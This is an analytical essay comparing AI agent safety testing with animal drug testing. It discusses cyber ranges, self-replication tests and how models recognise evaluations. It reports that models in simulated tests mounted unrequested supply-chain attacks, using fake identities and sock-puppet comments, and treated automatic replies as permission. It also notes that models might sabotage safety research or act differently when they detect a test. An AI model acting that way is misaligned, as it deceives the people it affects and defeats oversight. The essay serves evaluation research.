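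Unlike a drug, a pathogen can also become more dangerous while it is being studied. In 2011, a team in Rotterdam led by the virologist Ron Fouchier altered a strain of bird flu and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread between them through the air. Rewards for getting round faulty tasks similarly made agents in OpenAI's training runs more inclined to probe for weaknesses.

Critics of the ferret experiment asked whether anyone should do such work at all, given the harm an accident might cause, and in 2014 the US government paused its funding for some research of this kind for about three years. Drug testing is mostly used to decide whether a product is safe enough to give to patients. An evaluator who plans to switch off an agent's refusals and tell it to carry out attacks also needs to ask beforehand whether the test should be run at all.

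The comparison with pathogens also has weaknesses. A virus can't read about the laboratory, plan how to get past its filters or leave notes for other viruses, as OpenAI's agents did in their own test. An escaped virus also needs nothing from the laboratory, while in the 2026 incidents, as far as anyone has reported, the models stayed on their developers' computers and only their commands and programs got out. Developers could therefore stop the models, though not everything the models had already started. Developers also usually test an agent because they want to release it, whereas no laboratory studies smallpox for that purpose. Biosafety is therefore the better guide to building the boundary and deciding whether a test is worth its risks, but drug testing remains the closer comparison for deciding whether to release an agent.

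### The 5% figure

The most quoted number in that record comes from Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*. They collected 122 reviews covering 367 therapies for 54 diseases. They counted only the 281 therapies whose first animal study was at least ten years old, so that newer therapies would not count as failures before they had time to advance. Half of the 281 had reached a study in people, 40% had reached a randomised controlled trial, and 5% had been approved.

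Approval rates varied widely between diseases. Of the 281 therapies, 166 were for diseases of the heart and circulation, including stroke, and only about 1% of those won approval. The rate among the other 115 was roughly 10%. It was 20% for cancer and zero for mental disorders, though these figures are based on only 15 and 16 therapies respectively. Ineichen and colleagues also warn that they found the therapies through reviews about translation to humans, which researchers may be more inclined to write in fields that have had some success.

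People often quote the 5% figure imprecisely. *The 5% Problem*, a July 2026 paper on how other researchers have used the figure, gives it as the approval rate for therapies that "succeed in animal studies." But Ineichen and colleagues counted therapies tested in animals whatever the result, so some of the 95% that were not approved may never have looked promising.

The same study also reports a much more encouraging figure, an "86% concordance" between positive results in animals and in people. This is an average ratio, not the percentage of therapies for which animal and human results agreed. For 62 therapies with at least five animal studies each, the researchers compared the share of human studies with a positive result to the share of animal studies with one. On average, the human share was 0.86 times as large. If one therapy did half as well in people as in animals and another did twice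 as well, the two would roughly cancel out and give a ratio near 1, even though the animal results were misleading for both. Across all the studies of these therapies, 79% of animal studies, 62% of clinical studies and 50% of randomised trials were positive.

Animal tests can be useful even when most of the drugs that pass them fail in people, though critics sometimes treat the high failure rate as proof that animal results are worthless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 compounds would work in people. An animal test passes 8 of those 10 and correctly rejects 90% of the other 990, so it also passes 99 that don't work. Of the 107 compounds that go on to human trials, 99 fail, or about 93%. Yet a compound that passed the test has about a 7.5% chance of working, up from 1% before the test. The failure rate alone isn't enough to judge such a test, because that also requires knowing how the rejected compounds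 would have done in people, and those are never given to people.

The choice of what to count matters just as much. *Animal to human translation*, a review of studies of this kind, cites an analysis of 101 articles that had reported promising new treatments based on animal data. Researchers took 16 of the treatments into clinical trials and got a positive result for 12. The success rate is 75% if one counts only the treatments that reached trials, and 12% if one includes the rest. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents, reports that only 3 of the 83 drug therapies with usable results in people were new drugs approved for the use the researchers had tested. Another 29 were approved for some other use.

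Some of the failures reflect how poorly the animals stood in for patients. Researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while the typical stroke patient is old and has other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received the drug about 9.5 minutes after their hearts stopped, and people received it after about 19.4 minutes. Poor experimental methods also contributed. After the stroke drug NXY-059 failed in people, Ford reports, a review found that 60% of the animal studies behind it had not properly assigned animals to treatment at random. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that weak design in both animal studies and early human trials explains much of the gap between early promise and final approval.

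This part of the record bears mainly on model-organism research, because it concerns whether a treatment that worked on the stand-in also works on the patient. A planted backdoor is like a stroke induced in a healthy young rat, in that the researcher knows when and how it happened and little else is wrong with the subject. A detector that finds planted backdoors may miss a fault that arose unplanned during training and is tangled up with everything else the model learned. Researchers can borrow a remedy from well-run trials and have one team plant the faults while another searches for them without knowing what they are. Song and colleagues suggest something similar, with outsiders building model organisms to audit companies' internal methods.

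### How well animals warn of harm

Evaluators usually run sandbox tests to find out whether an agent is dangerous, so animal testing's record on toxicity is more relevant to them than its record on cures. The toxicity record is also rather better. Olson and colleagues (2000) gathered data from 12 drug companies on 150 compounds that had harmed people during clinical development. They counted 221 toxic effects, since some compounds had more than one. Animal studies had shown a matching toxicity for 71% of these effects. Rodent studies alone would have predicted 43%, and studies in larger animals alone 63%.

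If tests on rodents and on larger animals had missed harms independently, the two together would have caught 1 − (0.57 × 0.37), or about 79%, of them. They caught 71%, so they tended to miss the same harms. Two sandboxes could easily miss the same problems too, especially if one team designed both.

Supporters of animal testing have often cited Olson's study as proof that it works, but *Are animal models predictive for humans?* disputes that reading at length. Every compound in the survey had harmed people, so a test that flagged every compound as harmful would have scored 100% instead of 71%. The survey therefore can't show how often animals react badly to compounds that are harmless to humans.

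Critics' figures are open to the same sort of objection. *The Nuremberg Code subverts human health and safety by requiring animal modeling* cites a 1990 report by Heywood on drugs so toxic that companies withdrew them from trials or from the British market. Animal data matched the severe human reactions only 14% of the time. But these drugs had all got through animal testing, so the sample consists largely of cases where that testing failed. A fair assessment needs both the share of hazards that a test catches and the share of harmless candidates that it clears.

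### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate agents, and 200 of them would do serious harm if released. A sandbox test catches 70% of the harmful agents and clears 85% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, although the 70% is close to Olson's figure.

The test catches 140 of the 200 hazardous agents and misses 60. Of the 800 harmless agents, it clears 680 and wrongly flags 120. That leaves 740 agents with a clean result, and 60 of them are hazardous:

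60 / (60 + 680) ≈ 8%

A clean result lowers the risk that an agent is dangerous from 20% to about 8%, so about one in twelve cleared agents is still dangerous. Only 140 of the 260 flagged agents, or about 54%, are hazardous, so an alarm is a good reason to investigate further but does not prove that an agent is hazardous.

The risk that remains after a clean result depends heavily on the share of hazardous agents the test catches. If that share falls from 70% to 35% because hazardous agents behave well whenever they recognise a test, the remaining risk is 16%. If the share falls to 15%, the test flags hazardous and harmless agents equally often, so a clean result leaves the risk unchanged at 20%. The developer would see mostly clean results in all three cases.

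The risk that remains after a clean result also depends on the starting risk. If half of the candidates were hazardous, the original test would leave a risk of about 26%. Evaluators rarely know the starting risk for a new kind of agent, so they should be wary of precise probabilities of safety based on a clean test.

Real animal tests seem to do worse than the invented one. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) summarises an earlier industry analysis of 182 drugs. When animals showed no toxicity of a given kind, people showed none either in 86% of cases. Liu and Fan describe this as strong prediction, but the analysis's other figures make it less impressive. The animal studies caught 48% of the human toxicities and correctly cleared 84% of the cases without one. Together, these figures imply that about 80% of all cases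 were free of the toxicity in people. A clean animal result therefore lowered the risk from roughly 20% to 14%, compared with 8% in the invented example.

Liu and Fan, who work at the drug company Johnson & Johnson, then ran their own, far larger comparison, covering 7,565 drugs. They relied mainly on likelihood ratios, which don't depend on how common a harm is. The ratio for an alarm is the share of hazardous drugs the test flags divided by the share of harmless drugs it flags. In the invented example, this is 70/15, or about 4.7. The corresponding ratio for a clean result is 85/30, or about 2.8. A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information, and researchers generally regard anything above 10 as strong.

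Some warning signs in animals were very informative. When a conventional small-molecule drug lowered animals' count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, the ratio for the same effect in people was 16. The ratio was above 300 for hepatitis caused by the immune system, but only 2.2 for "hepatotoxicity", a vague label that covers many kinds of liver damage. If agents are like drugs in this respect, evaluators should record exactly what an agent did. "It published a malicious package on a public registry when it ran out of other options" would be more useful to whoever decides on release than "it showed misaligned behaviour".

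For most kinds of harm, Liu and Fan found a ratio close to 1, so a clean result in animals was little evidence that a drug would not cause that harm in people. *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests*, which is critical of animal testing, regards this as the decisive failure, because a clean result is what allows a drug to be tried in people. The data may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Liu and Fan used databases of reported effects, in which a missing entry may mean that nobody looked for that harm. They acknowledge that their counts of harms absent in both animals and people are estimates.

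Some harms also can't appear in animals, or researchers have no good way of noticing them there. Psychiatric disorders made up less than 1% of the effects recorded in animals but 5.4% of those that small-molecule drugs produced in people. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities*, a study of 108 cancer drugs, found that animal tests were poor at detecting neurological and psychiatric effects, among others. Testing more mice would not help much with this. Similarly, a sandbox without people in it will miss some harms however many times the evaluator runs it.

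### Fialuridine, TGN1412 and the question of dose

A 1993 phase 2 trial shows what can happen after a misleadingly clean result. American researchers gave fialuridine, a treatment for hepatitis B, to 15 patients, and five of them died of liver failure. According to Ford, the drug had entered the DNA of the patients' mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and killed their liver cells. The damage took weeks to appear, so a short trial could easily have missed it.

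TGN1412 was an antibody meant to activate certain immune cells. In a 2006 trial in London, six healthy volunteers received about one five-hundredth of the dose that had been safe for monkeys. All six had a violent immune reaction within hours and suffered organ failure, though they survived. Researchers later found that some of the monkeys' immune cells lack the molecule the drug acts on in humans, so giving the monkeys a higher dose would not have better predicted the human reaction. The trial staff had also dosed the volunteers minutes apart, before they could see how the first would react.

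Both cases show why researchers testing a drug in people have to assume that the animal tests may have missed something. Only 15 people took fialuridine in that trial and only six took TGN1412, which limited the harm when the animal results proved wrong. Neither case shows that animal testing was pointless, because nobody knows how many harmful compounds it had kept away from people.

Animal tests can also overstate a drug's danger. Toxicologists often give animals doses far above what a patient would take, so that any damage will show. Liu and Fan caution that the resulting harms may have little relevance to ordinary use. When they kept only cases in which animal and human exposure to the drug differed by no more than a factor of ten, 94 kinds of harm showed a statistically significant link between animals and people, compared with 850 in the full data. The number fell partly because few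 drugs had the necessary measurements.

A capability test with the safeguards off resembles a high-dose study. AISI's permissive runs are useful evidence of what models can do under such conditions, much as a high dose shows which organ a drug harms first. To estimate behaviour in ordinary use, an evaluator also has to test at something like the ordinary dose, with the released harness, safeguards and instructions. OpenAI's comparison of its bare research instructions with the ChatGPT set-up suggests that results under the two can differ greatly.

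### Replacing the animal

In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to phase out its animal-testing requirement for some drugs, including monoclonal antibodies, the class TGN1412 belonged to. According to The Scientist's *Is This the End of Animal Testing?*, the agency wants animal safety studies to become "the exception rather than the norm" within three to five years. The agency reports that it met its main goals for the first year (FDA, 2026).

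FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* (2025) proposes replacing animals with other stand-ins for people, such as computer models and "organs on chips", small devices in which living human cells line tiny channels of moving fluid. Drugs would still be tested on stand-ins before people, so the plan is a poor argument for skipping the sandbox. It does support choosing a stand-in for its accuracy rather than out of habit. As Ford points out, nobody fully validated mice and macaques before they became standard, and mice owe much of their popularity to being small, cheap to keep and easy to breed. An evaluator who reuses last year's imitation server because it is already running is also choosing a stand-in for convenience.

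Replacements for animal tests work best on narrow questions. Laboratory tests on human cells can already show whether a substance causes fever or irritates the skin, because scientists understand the mechanism and the answer is yes or no. Such tests do much less well with conditions such as depression, which involve a whole person over a long time. Similarly, a sandbox is better at showing whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw than how it will behave over months of work in a company.

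It is also difficult to prove that a new stand-in is better. Emulate, which makes organ chips, checks them partly against data from monkeys, so a chip that was right where the monkeys were wrong might look like a failure. The start-up Axiom instead combines images of liver cells with liver-toxicity data from tens of thousands of human trials. To replace the invented 70% and 85% with measured values, AI evaluators would need an equivalent record of what many agents did in the sandbox and what the same agents later did in use.

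## What a simulated environment leaves out

Until there are records comparing how agents behaved in a sandbox with how they later behaved in use, evaluators have to examine how the test environment differs from the real one and decide whether the differences matter. Fidelity is how closely a test environment matches the real conditions relevant to the question being asked. Transfer is the extent to which a result in the test environment also holds in the real one.

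A simulated environment can have high fidelity for one purpose and none for another. Suppose the evaluator gives Tallowmere Freight, the invented company, the same file-server software that real companies run, but no staff and no other machines. The evaluator can test whether an agent can exploit a flaw in that software, because every copy has the same flaw, but not whether the agent could trick an employee into giving up a password. Singh and colleagues make the same point with the example of a robot controller that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact on a real machine, because the simulated gripper was too perfect and the simulated clock lacked the small delays of a real one. Even if a simulated hand looks realistic as it closes on a cup, the simulation may not model the force of its grip accurately.

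If a simulation closely matches the real environment, there is reason to expect its results to hold there, but only a comparison with real-world results can establish that they do. Singh and colleagues recommend SIMPLER, a robotics method in which researchers run several controllers on paired real and simulated tasks and check whether the controllers rank in the same order in both. Even perfect agreement is evidence only about tasks like the ones studied.

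### Too easy and too hard at once

The Tallowmere test could overstate how well an agent would do in the real world, because it leaves out some of the obstacles found there. It has no IT manager who reads the logs every morning, and its server is never down for repairs on the day of the attack.

But the evaluator has also left out weaknesses that would make a real attack easier, such as a laptop that nobody has updated for six years or a spreadsheet of passwords on a shared drive. Cutting off the internet removes documentation and tools that a real attacker would use. Testing one agent at a time prevents it from working with others. In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents shared stolen credentials and divided up the work, which a test of a single agent would not have revealed.

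A simulation can therefore lead to both overestimates and underestimates of an agent's ability in the same test, and knowing that the environment was simulated isn't enough to tell which error is larger.

### A company network with no security team

AISI's network tests are the best-documented case. AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag puzzles. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and represented defensive monitoring poorly. So AISI began building its own cyber ranges, with a mix of operating systems, realistic network layouts and some defensive software.

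One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. AISI calls the simulated network small and weakly defended. Completing the range shows that a model can connect many stages of an attack on such a network without help.

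AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. The designers planted no route in. An agent had to find its own way to administrative control of the research department's Windows machines. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December the institute published these results:

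| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the models' results as a rapid advance since April, which seems right. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities but not how much of them a customer could use.

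The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system to respond to an alarm. This omission could matter a great deal, because the attacks were slow. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100% on the range, but their median runs took 15.4 hours and 42.6 hours. If a security team had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour, a 15.4-hour attack would go unnoticed about 20% of the time (0.9^15.4 ≈ 0.20), and a 42.6-hour attack about 1% of the time. The fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, would go unnoticed about 57% of the time.

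The 10% figure is invented, and a real team's chance of noticing would not stay constant. An agent that expected a security team might take more care to avoid detection, while one clumsy command could alert the team immediately. The range can't provide a better estimate, because it had nobody who might notice the agent.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other omissions from the range, drawing on AISI's technical report. The evaluators turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The machines lacked the latest security updates. The network had no real users, no outdated equipment and no connection to the cloud services that most companies now use to manage logins.

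Some of these omissions made the attack easier, but a tidy network without outdated equipment is harder to break into than many real ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. AISI ran every test with the internet off, and adds that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

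A misconfigured router in the range also changed what the results mean. The models were supposed to start outside the company's network and break into its outward-facing machines first. The router let them disguise their traffic as coming from inside, so they could reach the protected servers directly, though they still had no passwords. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", and plans to test the inside and outside starting points separately in the next version. The present results are strong evidence about an attacker who already has a foothold in the network, but much weaker evidence that the models could have got in from outside.

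A test with different gaps can help fill in what is missing. Irregular, which also ran tests for Anthropic, has agents attack current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model did substantially better than an earlier one on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The products are real, so the weaknesses almost certainly are too, but like Zero Energy, this test doesn't place the products in a working company.

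### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A failed break-in is weaker evidence about an agent's abilities than a successful one, because the agent might have succeeded with a better harness or more attempts. How much weaker it is depends on the test.

Suppose that an evaluator thinks an agent is as likely as not to have some dangerous ability. If the agent has it, the test reveals it half the time. If the agent lacks it, there is still a 1% chance that it passes because of a fault in the scoring. A pass then raises the probability that the agent has the ability from 50% to about 98%:

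(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.98

A failure lowers the probability only to about 34%:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.34

The evaluator can make a failure more informative by trying harder to draw the ability out. If the test would reveal the ability 90% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the agent has it to about 9%. One way is to let the agent work for longer. Most evaluators limit how much computing an agent may use, and AISI has found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears, how hard a task it can solve and how fast the field seems to be progressing. Repeating the test also helps, but an agent that fails ten independent attempts could still have a success rate as high as 26%.

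A model's failures in a simulated test are not a reliable guide to how later models will do. AISI's experts had watched earlier models struggle with the institute's ranges, and they still expected the new range, Zero Energy, to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. A developer who had taken GPT-5.6 Sol's failures as reassurance about the next generation would have been wrong within months.

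Success in a simulation proves only that the agent can succeed in that simulation. Whether it would also succeed in the real world depends on how hard the test was compared with the real task.

| | The agent succeeds | The agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| The test is easier than the real task | The agent has the skill, but real obstacles might stop it | The agent would probably fail at the real task too, if the evaluator tried hard to draw out its ability |
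| The test is harder than the real task | The agent could very probably do the real task | The agent might still manage the real task |

An agent's failure in an easy test can therefore be quite good evidence. If an agent with plenty of time, a good harness and no safeguards still can't get into a network that nobody is defending, a company with a competent security team has some reason to feel safe from that agent. But most test environments, like Zero Energy, are easier than reality in some ways and harder in others, so they don't fit neatly into either row.

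The asymmetry also applies to what an agent tends to do. One unrequested attack shows that the agent will sometimes attack unasked, but a hundred runs without one may show only that nothing in those runs prompted an attack. AISI, which tests whether models would sabotage safety research, acknowledges that a sophisticated model might do so only when it was confident of success, and that AISI's present method might miss this. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to add a similar caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

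### Copying itself, one step at a time

An evaluator can also make a task too easy by splitting it into parts. To spread without human help, a model would have to obtain money or computing power, copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from its developer's servers, start the copy on another machine and keep it running. In 2025 AISI released RepliBench, which tests the abilities a model would need to do this. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December, the institute reported that success rates on self-replication tests had risen above 60% in controlled settings, but judged that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

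These two findings are consistent. If a model has a 60% chance of getting through each of the four stages, and the chances are independent, it gets through all four about 13% of the time. It could improve its chances by retrying some stages, but at others one failure might end the attempt, because a developer who catches a model copying its weights is unlikely to let it try again. The tests also took place in simplified conditions, with nobody trying to stop the model. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI saw early signs of such autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

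AISI's judgement about the real world concerned the models of 2025 and may no longer hold. A simplified test is likely to leave out tedious obstacles, such as opening an email account without a phone number. Mythos 5 opened an account this way on the live internet during one of Anthropic's tests, though it was not trying to copy itself.

### From written answers to work at the bench

Written biology tests leave out even more, since a model can answer every question about a laboratory procedure without anyone carrying it out. Results on these tests had suggested that models could greatly help beginners. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from Britain's science ministry about the December report, stated that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. It also claimed that they were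 helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been out of reach.

Hong and colleagues published a much more direct test in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic material. Participants were randomly assigned to have access to AI models or to the internet only. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%), so one more success in the AI group would have nearly closed the gap.

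The trial is good evidence that a high score on a written test doesn't translate directly into success in a laboratory. A written test doesn't measure whether a beginner knows which question to ask, can recognise that a culture has gone wrong, or can carry out the advice without practice.

The trial is poor evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The ministry's claim and the trial could both be right, because a model might help a beginner with one task without getting the beginner through all of them.

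The trial also has gaps. Its participants used models from mid-2025, and later models may help more. The researchers gave them safer tasks that call for skills similar to those needed to make a dangerous virus, so even this experiment with real people and real cells only simulated what the researchers most wanted to know about.

### Copied websites and the weakest link

Many tests of ordinary office and shopping agents use copies of websites. WebArena, for example, gives an agent web applications that the researchers host themselves. ToolSandbox gives an agent imitation tools that keep track of what the agent has done, so an early mistake can affect a later step. Researchers can reset both environments, which lets them compare agents fairly.

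A simulated copy of an online shop doesn't change its layout overnight, run out of stock halfway through an order, require a visitor to prove that it is human, or charge a real card. These omissions make the agent look better than it is. But some tasks may be easier on the live site, where the shop may have a helpful assistant and the agent can search the open web for help with a confusing form.

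Simulated users cause similar problems. In some tests a second model plays the customer, and it may answer more promptly and clearly than a person would. A real customer may change her mind or misunderstand the agent. She may also correct a booking the agent made for the wrong day, which a score for the agent alone would not reflect. Singh and colleagues point out that people can hide a system's failures as well as add delays. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of AI-written code that works but that users often misunderstand and misapply. They cite a review which found that fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 took account of how people and AI interact.

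The most direct way to measure transfer would be to follow SIMPLER's design. Researchers would give the same agents the same tasks on the copy and on the live site, with simulated customers and with real ones, then compare the agents' scores and ranking. Without that comparison, a high score on the copy, even a repeatable one, doesn't show how well the results transfer.

Singh and colleagues have a rule for cases like this, where the evidence is good in some respects and poor in others. They list 15 dimensions of a test environment, such as how well it records what happened, how realistic its network is and how well it contains the system. A reviewer grades the evidence on each dimension as strong, moderate, weak or absent, always in relation to a particular claim. The support for the claim is then the lowest grade among the dimensions that the claim needs:

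*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), over every dimension *d* that claim *D* depends on

Suppose an agent does well on WebArena and ToolSandbox, and its developer claims that it is safe to use with customers' real accounts. The researchers kept complete records and can rerun every task, so the evidence on those two dimensions is strong. They didn't test whether an attacker could mislead the agent with text planted on a web page, and they did little to establish what harm its mistakes would do in reality, so the evidence there is weak. They have no evidence that permission checks would limit what the agent can do with a real account, so that dimension is graded "absent". The lowest grade decides the result, so the test gives the developer's claim no support, whatever the agent's score.

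Under this rule, running ten times as many tasks would raise none of the low grades. Testing the permission checks would raise the lowest grade to at least "weak", but further progress would also require improving the other two weak dimensions. The developer could also make a narrower claim, such as "The agent completes these tasks with these imitation tools". That claim doesn't depend on real accounts, so the evidence for it can be strong.

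The rule gives a similar result for Zero Energy. AISI has strong evidence that the Astra models can take over a well-configured network from a position inside it when nobody responds. Even with 23 successful runs, the range provides no evidence that they could do so against an alert security team.

The weakest-link rule sets only an upper limit on how much confidence a claim deserves, and the right level can be lower. If a claim depends on four assumptions, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only about 41%, though none looks especially weak. The result also depends on which dimensions the reviewer counts as necessary. Singh and colleagues say that nobody may drop a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, but two honest reviewers could still disagree about which dimensions are necessary.

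The rule also suits claims of safety better than warnings. Zero Energy can't support the claim that an Astra model would defeat a security team, but a company would be foolish to take that as a reason not to prepare for one. Strengthening a network that turns out to have been safe costs little, and the NCSC reasonably advised organisations to act on the result.

### Unrequested attacks on a simulated internet

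Results about what an agent chooses to do are the hardest to carry over from a simulation. In September 2026, AISI published a test of this kind, which it had run on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. AISI tested whether the model, while working on a security exercise, would attack software outside the exercise. The test ran in a full simulation, so no live system was at risk, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking.

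GPT-6 Astra often succeeded at a simulated supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the evaluators first gave the model a summary of earlier attempts that had failed. The model then chose a piece of third-party software, wrote the malicious code and invented identities under which to submit it. It sent in harmless contributions to build trust and posted comments from other fake accounts supporting its work, until the simulated reviewer approved the code.

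Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then changed the instructions to restrict the exercise to a list of local components. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

The test shows that Astra will sometimes mount a long and deceptive attack that nobody requested, and that clearer instructions don't entirely prevent it. One such run is enough to establish the tendency. The finding is more believable because agents took similar unsanctioned action against real people in AISI's live-internet runs in July, although most of it came from Mythos 5. AISI concludes only that it is "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation.

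The test can't show how often Astra would do this in use. For the model to attack somebody during ordinary work, it would have to get into a comparable situation, choose to attack and get past the safeguards. Suppose that one task in 10,000 creates such a situation and that the safeguards stop 99% of attacks. The chance of an attack on any one task would then be

0.0001 × 0.292 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000003

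or about one in 3.4 million. If customers gave the model 100 million tasks, they could expect about 29 attacks. AISI measured only the 0.292, and only in its own simulation. The other two numbers are invented, and changing either by a factor of ten would change the answer by the same factor.

Even the 29.2% depends on how the evaluators imitated people. A real reviewer might have been more or less suspicious than the simulated one. Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither of the older models did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The simulation may therefore have produced some attacks that a person could have prevented by refusing, though treating an automatic message as permission for a crime is still bad behaviour.

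Simulated tests may not even rank models correctly, let alone measure accurate rates. Astra looks more than four times as bad as GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test, but about twice as good in OpenAI's simulation of ordinary use of its coding agent. In that simulation, with 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra, or about one for every 1,600 tasks, and 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

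Both results could be right. OpenAI looked for any serious misconduct in everyday coding work, while AISI looked for one kind of attack in a hacking exercise that had already gone badly. A model could easily behave better than its predecessor in the first setting and worse in the second. The totals also don't show differences between kinds of misconduct. For example, OpenAI's simulation flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. OpenAI's figures are probably more relevant to a company that wants a coding assistant, and AISI's to one that plans to let the model hack with its classifiers off.

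According to AISI, the main limitation of its result is that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently because of them. Correcting the 29.2% figure for this would require knowing how often it happened and whether it made the model more or less willing to attack.

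## When the agent can tell that it is being tested

According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra often wrote in its reasoning that AISI's supply-chain test might be a simulation, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the test would be much weaker evidence that it would attack a real target.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers often use the same term for a model's stated belief that it is in a test, so it is easy to confuse three claims: that a model can tell tests from real use, that it says so without being asked, and that it behaves differently as a result. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) treats these as separate questions. Evidence for one does not establish the next, because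 a model may recognise a test without saying so or changing its behaviour.

### Telling a test from real use

The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognize a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it came from one. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, did this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) recount in *EvalDetectBench*.

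Li and colleagues updated the method with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each of 12 models up to five questions about every transcript. Most questions were direct, but a few were indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would probably harm anyone in the real world. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test, so four out of five gives 0.8. The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

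These scores depend a good deal on how researchers set up the measurement. On two sets of test transcripts, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the conversation, but usually did when asked where the conversation came from. The scores also depend on which real transcripts researchers choose. All the models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models, so taking most of the real transcripts from Claude would raise the scores even if no model had become better at recognising tests.

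Asking a model whether it is being tested also suggests the possibility to it. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They also have to assume that the model answers honestly, an assumption nobody has yet tested.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found a much wider gap between tests and real use. They work at OpenAI, so they could use real ChatGPT conversations. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py".

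### What a model says unprompted

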